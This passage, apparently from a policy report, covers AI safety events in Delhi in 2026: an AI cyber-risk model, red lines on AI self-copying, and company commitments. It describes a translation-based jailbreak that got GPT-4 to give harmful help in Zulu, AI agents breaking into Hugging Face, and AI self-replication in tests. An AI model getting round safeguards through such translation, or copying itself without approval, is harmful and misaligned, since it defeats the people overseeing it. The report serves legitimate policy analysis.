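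They apply this to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur sending fake invoices to one state spying on another. The scenario they document most fully is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, criminal teams of about ten people break in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep them private.

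To estimate the chance of success, the team splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 kinds of step. The team leaves out three that are optional or that other steps already cover, and treats two kinds of preparation as certain to succeed. The attackers must complete all nine remaining steps. Each percentage in the table is the chance of completing a step once the attackers have completed the one before it.

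| Step | What the attackers must do | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that can do every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the flaw | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | Run their own code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery | Find the important files and backups | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
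| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection | Gather the files | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with their malware | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Impact | Encrypt the files and block recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |

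Multiplying the nine figures in the "no useful AI" column gives 6.4%. Although most steps are more likely than not to work, about 15 in 16 attempts fail at some step.

The other numbers take more guesswork. The team starts from roughly 700 criminals and gangs that attack with rented ransomware. It assumes that about 200 of them are ten-person teams, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten teams, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

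For attempts per year, the team got 150 by estimating how much work ten people can do, 350 by working backwards from known successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to keep its members motivated. It settled on 200. (The 350 assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own 6.4%, the same reasoning gives about 550, which is above the top of the range the team considered plausible.)

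A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack and brings the average cost to about $0.8 million. The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

To add AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance of initial access, or the number of attackers, if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answered, discussed their answers in a workshop, and answered again. This took 50 estimates from each expert for one scenario, so for the other eight scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five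 experts. The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario as a comparison, and the AI figures in the table come from that run.

With the AI of October 2025, multiplying the most likely values again gives about 12 teams making 215 attempts each, a success rate of about 10% and an annual loss of roughly $250 million. With an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, the loss is about $550 million. The calculation is crude because it ignores how unsure the estimators were.

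The team's own method is a simulation that picks one estimator at random, draws a value for every factor from that estimator's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, the most common result is about $103 million a year, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With the stronger AI, the most common result is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

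The original $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a long tail of much higher values, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, and on that basis the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the experts' habit of giving ranges that were too narrow.

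The nine human experts gave higher estimates of the increase in ransomware losses than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times higher. The eight scenarios that relied on the AI alone may therefore understate the problem, or the humans may have overstated it, and nobody has data that would settle which.

The model has other limitations. It assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders do nothing new in response. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase, yet neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. Every scenario starts with a human attacker, so the model does not cover an episode like the Hugging Face break-in. The "current" AI is now more than a year old, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably the better guide by December 2026.

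Murray and colleagues advise against using the model's exact numbers for decisions. A regulator who set a limit of $100 million a year for this kind of attack could not use the model to tell whether the limit had been exceeded.

The structure seems more useful than the totals. Because the factors multiply, the effect of a defence is easy to calculate. If faster patching cut the chance of initial access from 60% to 30%, the expected loss would halve, whatever it was to begin with. The researchers suggest adding guardrails as another factor, the chance that an attacker can get unrestricted use of the model. Anyone who disputes the result also has to identify which number is wrong, and most of the week's claims about risk were not specific enough to be challenged that way.

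### The demonstration fair

The fair was held in a third-floor room, and AI Safety Connect's *Demonstration Fair* page lists 39 people as attending. Exhibitors included Apart Research, UNESCO's India office, Accenture and Humane Intelligence, which showed software for running evaluations. The tools covered generative AI testing, defence against manipulation by AI, the safety of children's AI toys, and ethics teaching. Most were closer to ordinary product safety than to frontier safety, although the evaluation software could be used for both.

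### Two newcomers' account

Two attendees later published their impressions of the week. Theirs is a single account, and they described themselves as unfamiliar with policy and governance, so it is limited evidence on its own. It still usefully supplements press coverage that was mostly quotations from the stage.

They liked the conference much better than the main summit. It was smaller and better organised, and after a session they could walk up to researchers such as Stuart Russell and talk properly with them about their work. They particularly praised SaferAI's presentation for its concrete measures. They also praised the launch of a guide on whether governments should buy language models or build their own. The guide came from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and used Singapore as a case study.

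The attendees complained mainly about vagueness. They said that when they pressed people for specifics, many policymakers and some newer researchers could not name an evaluation or a report behind their claims about risk. Outsiders can't check this because the attendees identified none of these people, but it fits the published speeches, which also gave few specifics.

They also found too few technical people to talk to. The shortage seems to have been mostly in the audience, since the programme had a technical track and they enjoyed a detailed discussion between Russell and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI.

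They heard either nothing about concentration of power or no clear plan for addressing it. Schoof had talked about power that day, but only about how countries share it, not about what a single company or government might do with very capable AI.

The same two people had helped to run an independent, volunteer-funded meeting on AI safety on Tuesday 17 February. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. The organisers had put 15 to 20 people on a waiting list because the venue was small, but with so many absent, most of those on the list would probably have fitted in. After a chaotic round of introductions, the organisers set up tables on separate subjects, including threat models, expected capabilities and whether to pause AI development. They found that people working on AI safety in India often did not know about one another, and a WhatsApp group of around 180 formed during the week.

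## The workshop on unacceptable AI risks

One side session at the Wednesday conference was about red lines. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that governments prohibit regardless of its benefits. It can restrict what people may do with a system, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, or the system's own behaviour, such as breaking into computers. A ban on such behaviour would apply even if a user asked for the break-in.

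AI Safety Connect's registration page for the session, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", described its purpose as finding out where red lines already exist, where countries agree on them, and how to turn that agreement into global rules. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank on severe AI risks, co-hosted the session, according to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, its newsletter from the week after the summit.

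### The listed speakers

The registration page listed nine speakers:

- Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's technology ambassador
- Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira, who advises Brazil's foreign ministry on AI
- Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute
- Wan Sie Lee, who directs AI governance and safety at IMDA, a Singaporean government agency
- Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the EU's AI Act through it
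- Paolo Benanti, a priest and professor who advises the Vatican on AI
- Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Pauline Charazac of CeSIA
- Niki Iliadis of the nonprofit The Future Society

No published account confirms which of them spoke. CeSIA's newsletter confirms that the workshop took place but names no speakers, and the only talk by Charazac that it reports from that week was at a different event. The campaign behind the workshop later said its events had drawn representatives of Brazil, Denmark, Japan, Singapore and the EU. This statement is consistent with the list, but it covers six workshops in five countries.

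Red lines were discussed in at least two other places in Delhi that day. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a panel on enforcing them at Bharat Mandapam as part of the official summit, according to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* describes a civil society roundtable across town, in which The Future Society was also a partner.

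### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The workshop built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a short public statement. CeSIA launched it on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. According to the launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, some of the team thought after the Paris summit that they could finish the call in ten days, but it took about seven months.

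The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Mary Robinson and several senior Chinese scientists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their employers did not. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, signed as an organisation.

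The organisers got such a broad coalition partly by leaving things out. They centred the text on losing "meaningful human control" rather than on human extinction because, they said, most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. They also did not endorse any particular red line. The website gives examples, such as bans on AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on systems that nobody can switch off, but the organisers leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

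The website's timetable was also less ambitious than the headline demand. It suggested that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch them. Either step would only begin a treaty process, and treaties with inspectors usually take years. The organisers could therefore have met this timetable and still missed their deadline for working, enforceable rules.

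### What a red line needs

A usable red line needs a definition precise enough to test, a way to detect a breach, a body that decides whether one has happened, and a consequence. Drink-driving law has all four: a limit in milligrams of alcohol, a breath test, a court, and the loss of a licence.

AI that copies itself without authorisation is a good candidate to try this on. The World Economic Forum (2025) used it as an example of a behavioural red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that self-copying is easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions. The article recommended describing what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them.

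Suppose the rule is that an AI system must not start a working copy of itself without explicit approval from a person responsible for it. Some cases are easy and others are not:

| Case | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| A company starts ten more copies of its chatbot for the evening rush | No |
| An agent copies its model's files to a stranger's server and runs them there | Yes |
| An agent splits a job among helpers that run the same model, as its developer intended | Probably not, if approval can cover a whole class of copies |
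| An agent told to "keep the service running" rents a second server and starts a copy | Unclear, because the instruction was so general |
| An agent that can't reach its own files installs a similar free model on a stranger's server and passes on its notes and goals | Unclear, because this may not count as a copy |

Regulators could settle the rented-server case by requiring each approval to state how many copies may run and where. The free model is harder, because a rule covering any model that an agent installs would also cover a small model installed to sort someone's holiday photos.

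The campaign's own sample wording is much broader. It would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of" copying or significantly improving themselves without authorisation. Banning a capability lets regulators act before anything has gone wrong, but some systems may already have been able to copy themselves when the campaign launched. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant linked a December 2024 paper reporting that AI systems had copied themselves in tests. Another replied that this showed only that copying was possible in principle, and that current systems could not do it at full scale on the internet. That exchange took place in 2025, and the forecast the campaign cites gave a median date of 2027 for systems able to spread online by themselves. A capability ban would therefore need a threshold, and governments would have to decide what to do about models already past it.

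Detection could happen before or after release. Before release, testers can give a model access to its own files in a sealed network and see what it does. Deliberate attackers pose a problem for testing beyond the limits raised at the Tuesday briefing. Random tests estimate how often a model fails on ordinary requests, but an attacker searches for a request that makes it fail. For this reason, the OECD.AI article argues that statistical error bounds are not enough.

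Copies of a model could multiply quickly after release, so a fast response is important. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become about 1,000 after ten days and about a million after twenty. Large models need expensive hardware, so real growth would probably be much slower, but the developer might not know that a copy had escaped.

Many supporters of red lines would put the burden of proof on the developer. A group of Chinese and Western scientists took this position in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence. The OECD.AI article says that developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It accepts that they would then have to start the design again, as a nuclear operator would with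 a reactor it could not show to be safe. With this burden of proof, a government that signed up to a modest-looking ban on self-copying might be agreeing to halt most frontier AI development.

If a copy of a company's model turned up on a rented server and the company said an engineer had approved it, someone would have to decide whether that was true. The company would have an obvious interest in the answer, and its home government might too. The campaign proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could contribute. Such a body would need the company's logs and probably weeks to read them. The copy might act in the meantime, so someone closer to the server would need the power to shut it down before the dispute was settled.

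Deciding what should follow a breach is also difficult. The campaign wants national regulators to impose severe penalties, but a fine does not retrieve a copy of a model. The OECD.AI article makes a similar point about any irreversible loss of control, and so relies mainly on refusing permission in advance. Severe penalties also give developers, who will often be the first to know of a breach, a reason to keep quiet. Regulators could reduce the penalty for developers who report promptly, as long as it was still large enough to deter breaches.

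If a state is the violator, it will face consequences only if other states find out. The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but a LessWrong commenter objected that the treaty had no verification and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. An organiser replied that this was why the Call mentions verification and enforcement. The website now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles. That is a better precedent, although chemical stockpiles are much easier to count than copies of a file.

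### The complaint that the lines were too low

The two newcomers who wrote about their week in Delhi were unimpressed by the workshop. They thought it repeated familiar ideas to people who mostly agreed already. They considered the limits under discussion minimal, for example that AI must not be allowed to cause deaths or to produce child sexual abuse material, and heard no clear account of how anyone would enforce them. Theirs is the only published description of the discussion, so it may be unfair to anyone who did discuss enforcement.

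The agreement at the workshop is unsurprising because, of the nine listed speakers, three worked for the two organisations that manage the Call, and Benifei had signed it. AISC had also signed it.

The organisers deliberately start with minimal lines. The campaign's website describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. At the launch, Segerie said that if nations cannot agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). Dario Amodei made a similar case to the Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside systems for evaluation and verification.

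This is a good defence of modest lines, because a narrow ban with inspectors would set a precedent for inspection, and states could extend the ban later. It is a poor defence of vague lines such as "AI must not cause deaths". That line is hardly minimal, since it would rule out many medical and military systems, and nobody could test for it as it stands. Most countries already ban child sexual abuse material, so a new agreement to ban it would add something only if it came with better detection or enforcement.

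Segerie has conceded part of this. When a critic online asked what the lines were, Segerie agreed that some proposed red lines are "pretty useless" and that some might even do harm. The newcomers' complaint about enforcement applies better to the workshop than to the campaign, whose website sets out a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body but does not explain how to get the United States and China to accept them. *AI red lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, still listed "Who could be the champion now?" among its open questions.

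### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Call demanded. The red lines that do exist are older than the Call. In the EU, the AI Act bans certain uses, including social scoring. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO endorsed a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement, which has no inspectors, is probably the closest the two countries have come to a shared red line.

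The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines in Delhi, but CeSIA complained that the declaration there was entirely voluntary. Their next opportunity was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where they wanted an outcome document listing clear and verifiable red lines. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named red lines as one of four priorities there, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Delegations from 163 countries came, and the co-chairs published a summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as digital divides, capacity, human rights, child protection and international cooperation.

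Political support grew after the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called on governments to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) put the number at 21, including the Netherlands but not the United States or China. At the Security Council that week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recounts.

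The United States and China made a small deal of their own after a summit in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' wording. The American text refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Both governments promised to talk about incidents but did not prohibit anything. A working channel could still help with detection if they use it.

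On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That target is about eleven months later than the Call's deadline. Participants at the summit also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and repeated an older request that states start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Those weapons are on the campaign's list of possible red lines.

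## The company commitments and the industry meeting of 19 February

At the main summit on Thursday morning, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the Delhi commitments), a set of voluntary promises by companies. None of them bans anything, whereas Wednesday's workshop had discussed bans that governments might impose. That evening AISC and the advisory firm DGA Group held a meeting for industry at the Imperial Hotel, where Cyrus Hodes welcomed the commitments and said more was needed.

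### The two pledges

The minister's speech makes it hard to tell how many pledges there are. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) has Vaishnaw announcing "two significant commitments" and then numbering four, but the third and fourth only repeat parts of the second. A news agency report, ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), quotes the same passage as one sentence, so the third and fourth are probably fragments of that sentence.

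There are two pledges, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives their titles.

Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies will publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next AI summit, according to the text carried by ThePrint. "Taxonomized" means sorted into categories, such as occupations or types of task. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international effort, and they must keep their privacy promises to users. The aim is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education.

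The second commitment is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The companies will test their systems' multilingual abilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". Each company chooses its tools, its benchmarks and which systems to test. The companies will also work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages and cultures.

Only the first pledge has a deadline. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027. In *The Big Picture* (2026), its review of the summit, the consultancy The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. That framework is voluntary and drew 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

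The second pledge is very easy to keep. A company could test one model in Hindi and Swahili, on a benchmark of its own design, and have done most of what it promised. The first is better because it requires a published product by a set date, but the companies can choose their own categories. If one company sorts its data by occupation and another by task, a labour ministry could not combine their figures to see how many accountants use AI.

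The Asia Group names 11 signatories. Seven are North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket), and none are Chinese. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) puts the number at 13, and Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage by their first names, so The Asia Group's list is probably missing a company or two.

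### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Reporters disagreed about what kind of promises these were. Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". TIME observed that they did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. A comparison with the Seoul commitments of May 2024 supports TIME's reading.

Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks (text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the purpose was to get companies to identify their own red lines and plan what they would do if a model crossed one.

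| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies assess | The risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | The multilingual abilities of whichever systems they choose |
| Threshold | Each company says what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable | None |
| What follows from a bad result | The company must not develop or deploy the model if it can't keep the risk below the threshold | Nothing specified |
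| What companies publish | A safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Statistics on AI use, by the Geneva summit of 2027 |
| Role of outsiders | Companies explain how governments and others take part in assessing risk | Companies work with governments and local groups on datasets and tests |

The Seoul companies also promised to do adversarial testing and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Delhi commitments have no equivalent of either promise.

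If a company found that its new model would help anyone make a nerve agent when asked in Tamil, the Seoul commitments would require it to compare this result with its threshold, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the safeguards didn't work. The company would already have met the Delhi commitments by running the test in Tamil.

The Delhi commitments did not replace the Seoul ones, though, and all seven North American companies on the Asia Group's list had signed in Seoul. The four Indian companies were not among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, so they joined a "frontier AI" agreement without promising anything about severe risks. This probably matters little for now, because their models are some way behind the frontier. It would matter more if Sarvam succeeds in building frontier models, which DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026)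 says the company intends to do.

### How well companies kept the Seoul promises

Companies did best on publishing safety frameworks. The number of signatories had grown to 20 by April 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so publication was common but probably not universal.

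The frameworks are difficult to compare. Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that the signatories had no common, precise definition of the thresholds. One company might call a model intolerable if it gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another might do so only if the model could help an expert do something new. Both would have kept the promise to set a threshold but could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

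The record on openness is mixed. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. Google, which published the details some weeks after the release, said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute is partly about timing, which matters because outsiders cannot use test results to object to a release if they see them only afterwards.

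The promise not to develop or deploy a model that poses intolerable risks is the strongest of the Seoul promises and the hardest to check. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and can revise its framework if it dislikes the result. If a company has never cancelled a model, its models may all have been tolerable, or its threshold may have been too lenient. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 could help to show which explanation is right, to the extent that the companies let them publish.

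### Whether multilingual testing is safety work

The best argument for counting the second Delhi pledge as safety work is that safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples mostly written in a few major languages, so a model can learn enough of a smaller language to answer questions in it without learning to refuse reliably.

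The best-known demonstration is from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach, three researchers at Brown University, used a free translation service to translate 520 harmful requests into various languages. They sent these to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and translated the replies back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79%. Those results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026, and developers have had years to fix this particular weakness. But the attack needed no technical skill, and a company that tests only in English would not notice if a new model had the same problem.

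Averages can also hide such a gap. Suppose a company tests its guardrails in 20 languages, and they fail 1% of the time in 19 of them and 40% of the time in the last. The average failure rate is about 3%, which looks reasonable. An attacker with a translation program will use the twentieth language, and a company free to choose its own "subset" of languages may never test it.

There are everyday risks as well. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health test translated from English into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so the translated test might leave out the symptoms that Indian users most need to ask about. A model that is fluent in Hindi could therefore pass the test and still give patients poor advice.

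Existing tests are also weak. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research review that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They welcome the Delhi pledge but fear it will become a "box-checking exercise" unless independent evaluators run tests and companies publish detailed results. Their example of better practice is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who told the designers which terms people use and what length of answer they prefer.

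DGA Group takes the pledge to mean that safety testing will extend to other languages, but the wording ThePrint published refers to capabilities, performance and "high-quality experiences for users". That wording allows safety testing but doesn't require it. A company could satisfy it by checking that its chatbot gives good crop advice in Marathi, without checking whether it refuses to help with a poison in Marathi.

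Hodes objected that the pledges leave the most severe risks alone, and I think most of the evidence is on that side.

A model that refused every harmful request in every language could still cause a loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not responding to a harmful request, so better tests in Telugu would not have stopped them.

The usage data would not help much with severe risks either. If users seek help with malware in 50 of every million conversations, a table rounded to a tenth of a per cent would show that 0.005% as zero. Such statistics are useful for learning which jobs are changing, which is their stated purpose in the pledge.

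### The industry meeting

Hodes made the objection at "Shared Responsibility: Industry and the Future of AI Safety", which began hours after the minister's announcement. Most of what is public about the evening comes from the organisers' press release, which The Tribune published as *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*. In it, Hodes called the commitments "important" but said "We need more", because they did not address how companies make safety decisions, how they assess risks before deployment, or how they are held accountable when things go wrong. Stuart Russell was a little more positive; according to Fortune, he thought any commitments were a good sign and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

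The first panel discussed how companies make safety decisions. The panelists were senior staff from Google DeepMind, the software company ServiceNow and the payments company Mastercard, and Amlan Mohanty of the think tank Carnegie India moderated. Only Google DeepMind builds frontier models, but the other two companies' views are also useful because large business customers can refuse to buy a system whose risks its developer won't explain.

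The second panel discussed how to deploy AI safely when countries' rules differ. Its members came from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Paul Triolo of DGA Group moderated. The panel looked for what the release calls "operational compatibility", which might mean that a company runs one set of tests and regulators in India, Europe and the United States all accept the results. That would save a lot of duplicated work, but companies would have a strong interest in making the shared tests easy.

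Two officials from the southern Indian state of Telangana had opened the evening. Duddilla Sridhar Babu, the state's IT minister, said that the Global South was not waiting for others to write safety standards: "We are writing them here, in real time, for 40 million people." He also offered Telangana as a "regulatory co-builder" with groups such as AISC.

The officials' example was more modest. Sanjay Kumar, the senior civil servant for industry and IT, described a state platform that anonymises public data and shares it with start-ups and researchers. The platform involves decisions about privacy, but it isn't a safety standard for frontier AI. A state government does have some power as a customer. Telangana could, for instance, refuse to buy any chatbot whose developer had not published safety results in Telugu, the state's main language. That would also attach a consequence to the morning's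 multilingual pledge, which otherwise has none.

Miailhe and Hodes ended by asking the companies for three things: a shared vocabulary for safety, a role for governments (including middle powers) as co-authors of standards, and something concrete at the next meeting, such as "a commitment, a pilot, or a metric". The release does not mention any company offering a commitment, pilot or metric that night.

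### China and export controls

The release does not mention China and lists no Chinese company or official among the participants. TIME noted that China was almost absent from the summit as a whole, which coincided with Chinese New Year. DGA Group, the evening's co-host, wrote afterwards that the absence left the two countries that lead frontier development "out of step" with the original aims of the summits.

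Hodes had said at Tuesday's briefing that AISC wants regular channels between the United States and China, but American policy was moving towards separation. The day after the industry meeting, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, according to The Asia Group. The United States also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

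Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls help safety. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, American companies have a longer lead and can more easily delay a risky model.

Safety cooperation is difficult because it requires each side to reveal information. Chips that report their location could help verify a treaty, but they could also help Washington enforce its export controls, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect that this was their purpose. A Chinese company that shares a dangerous finding about its own model might worry that American officials would use the finding to justify more restrictions. The two sides could still cooperate on narrow matters such as incident reporting, where both gain and neither has to open its data centres to the other.

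Companies already had some groundwork for cooperation. Zhipu was initially the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments, but the Carnegie Endowment points to parallel commitments within Chinese industry. DGA Group expected much of the work to move to bodies that welcome Chinese participants, such as IASEAI, whose board includes the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. It also expected conferences in Singapore and Shanghai later in 2026 to have Chinese delegations but no American ones, the reverse of the problem in Delhi.

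### What the signatories have done since

The deadline for signatories' usage data is the Geneva summit, which has not happened yet. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has promised to track the commitments from Seoul and Delhi before then.

For some companies, the pledges largely described work already under way. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published data in its Economic Index on how people use its models. Around the time of the summit, it was developing evaluations for local needs with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve its models' training data for Indian languages six months earlier. Cohere's research arm launched models covering more than 70 languages during the summit. This overlap makes companies more likely to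 keep the pledges, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the pledges caused the results.

Several signatories have since made promises that come closer to what Hodes asked for. On 29 September 2026, technology executives met President Trump at the White House to agree a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it, along with xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, which at least addresses who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The companies still design their own controls, as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) noted in its headline.

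The newest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had signed in Delhi. The White House accord may eventually have more force than the others, since Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering making it binding.

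## The ministers' panel of 20 February

AI Safety Connect held its last event of the week on Friday afternoon, as part of the official programme. Its registration page showed 128 attendees. Two of the five panelists were ministers: Josephine Teo, who runs digital policy in Singapore, and Gobind Singh Deo, who runs it in Malaysia. The others were Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy; Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI; and Jaan Tallinn.

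Eileen Donahoe, the moderator, argued that middle powers could shape frontier AI by pooling their resources and using their influence as customers. She asked what they should do first, since many people in the field think frontier AI may outgrow governments' ability to evaluate and govern it within 12 to 24 months. The panelists gave five different answers but had little time to debate them, so most of their disagreements have to be inferred from their separate replies.

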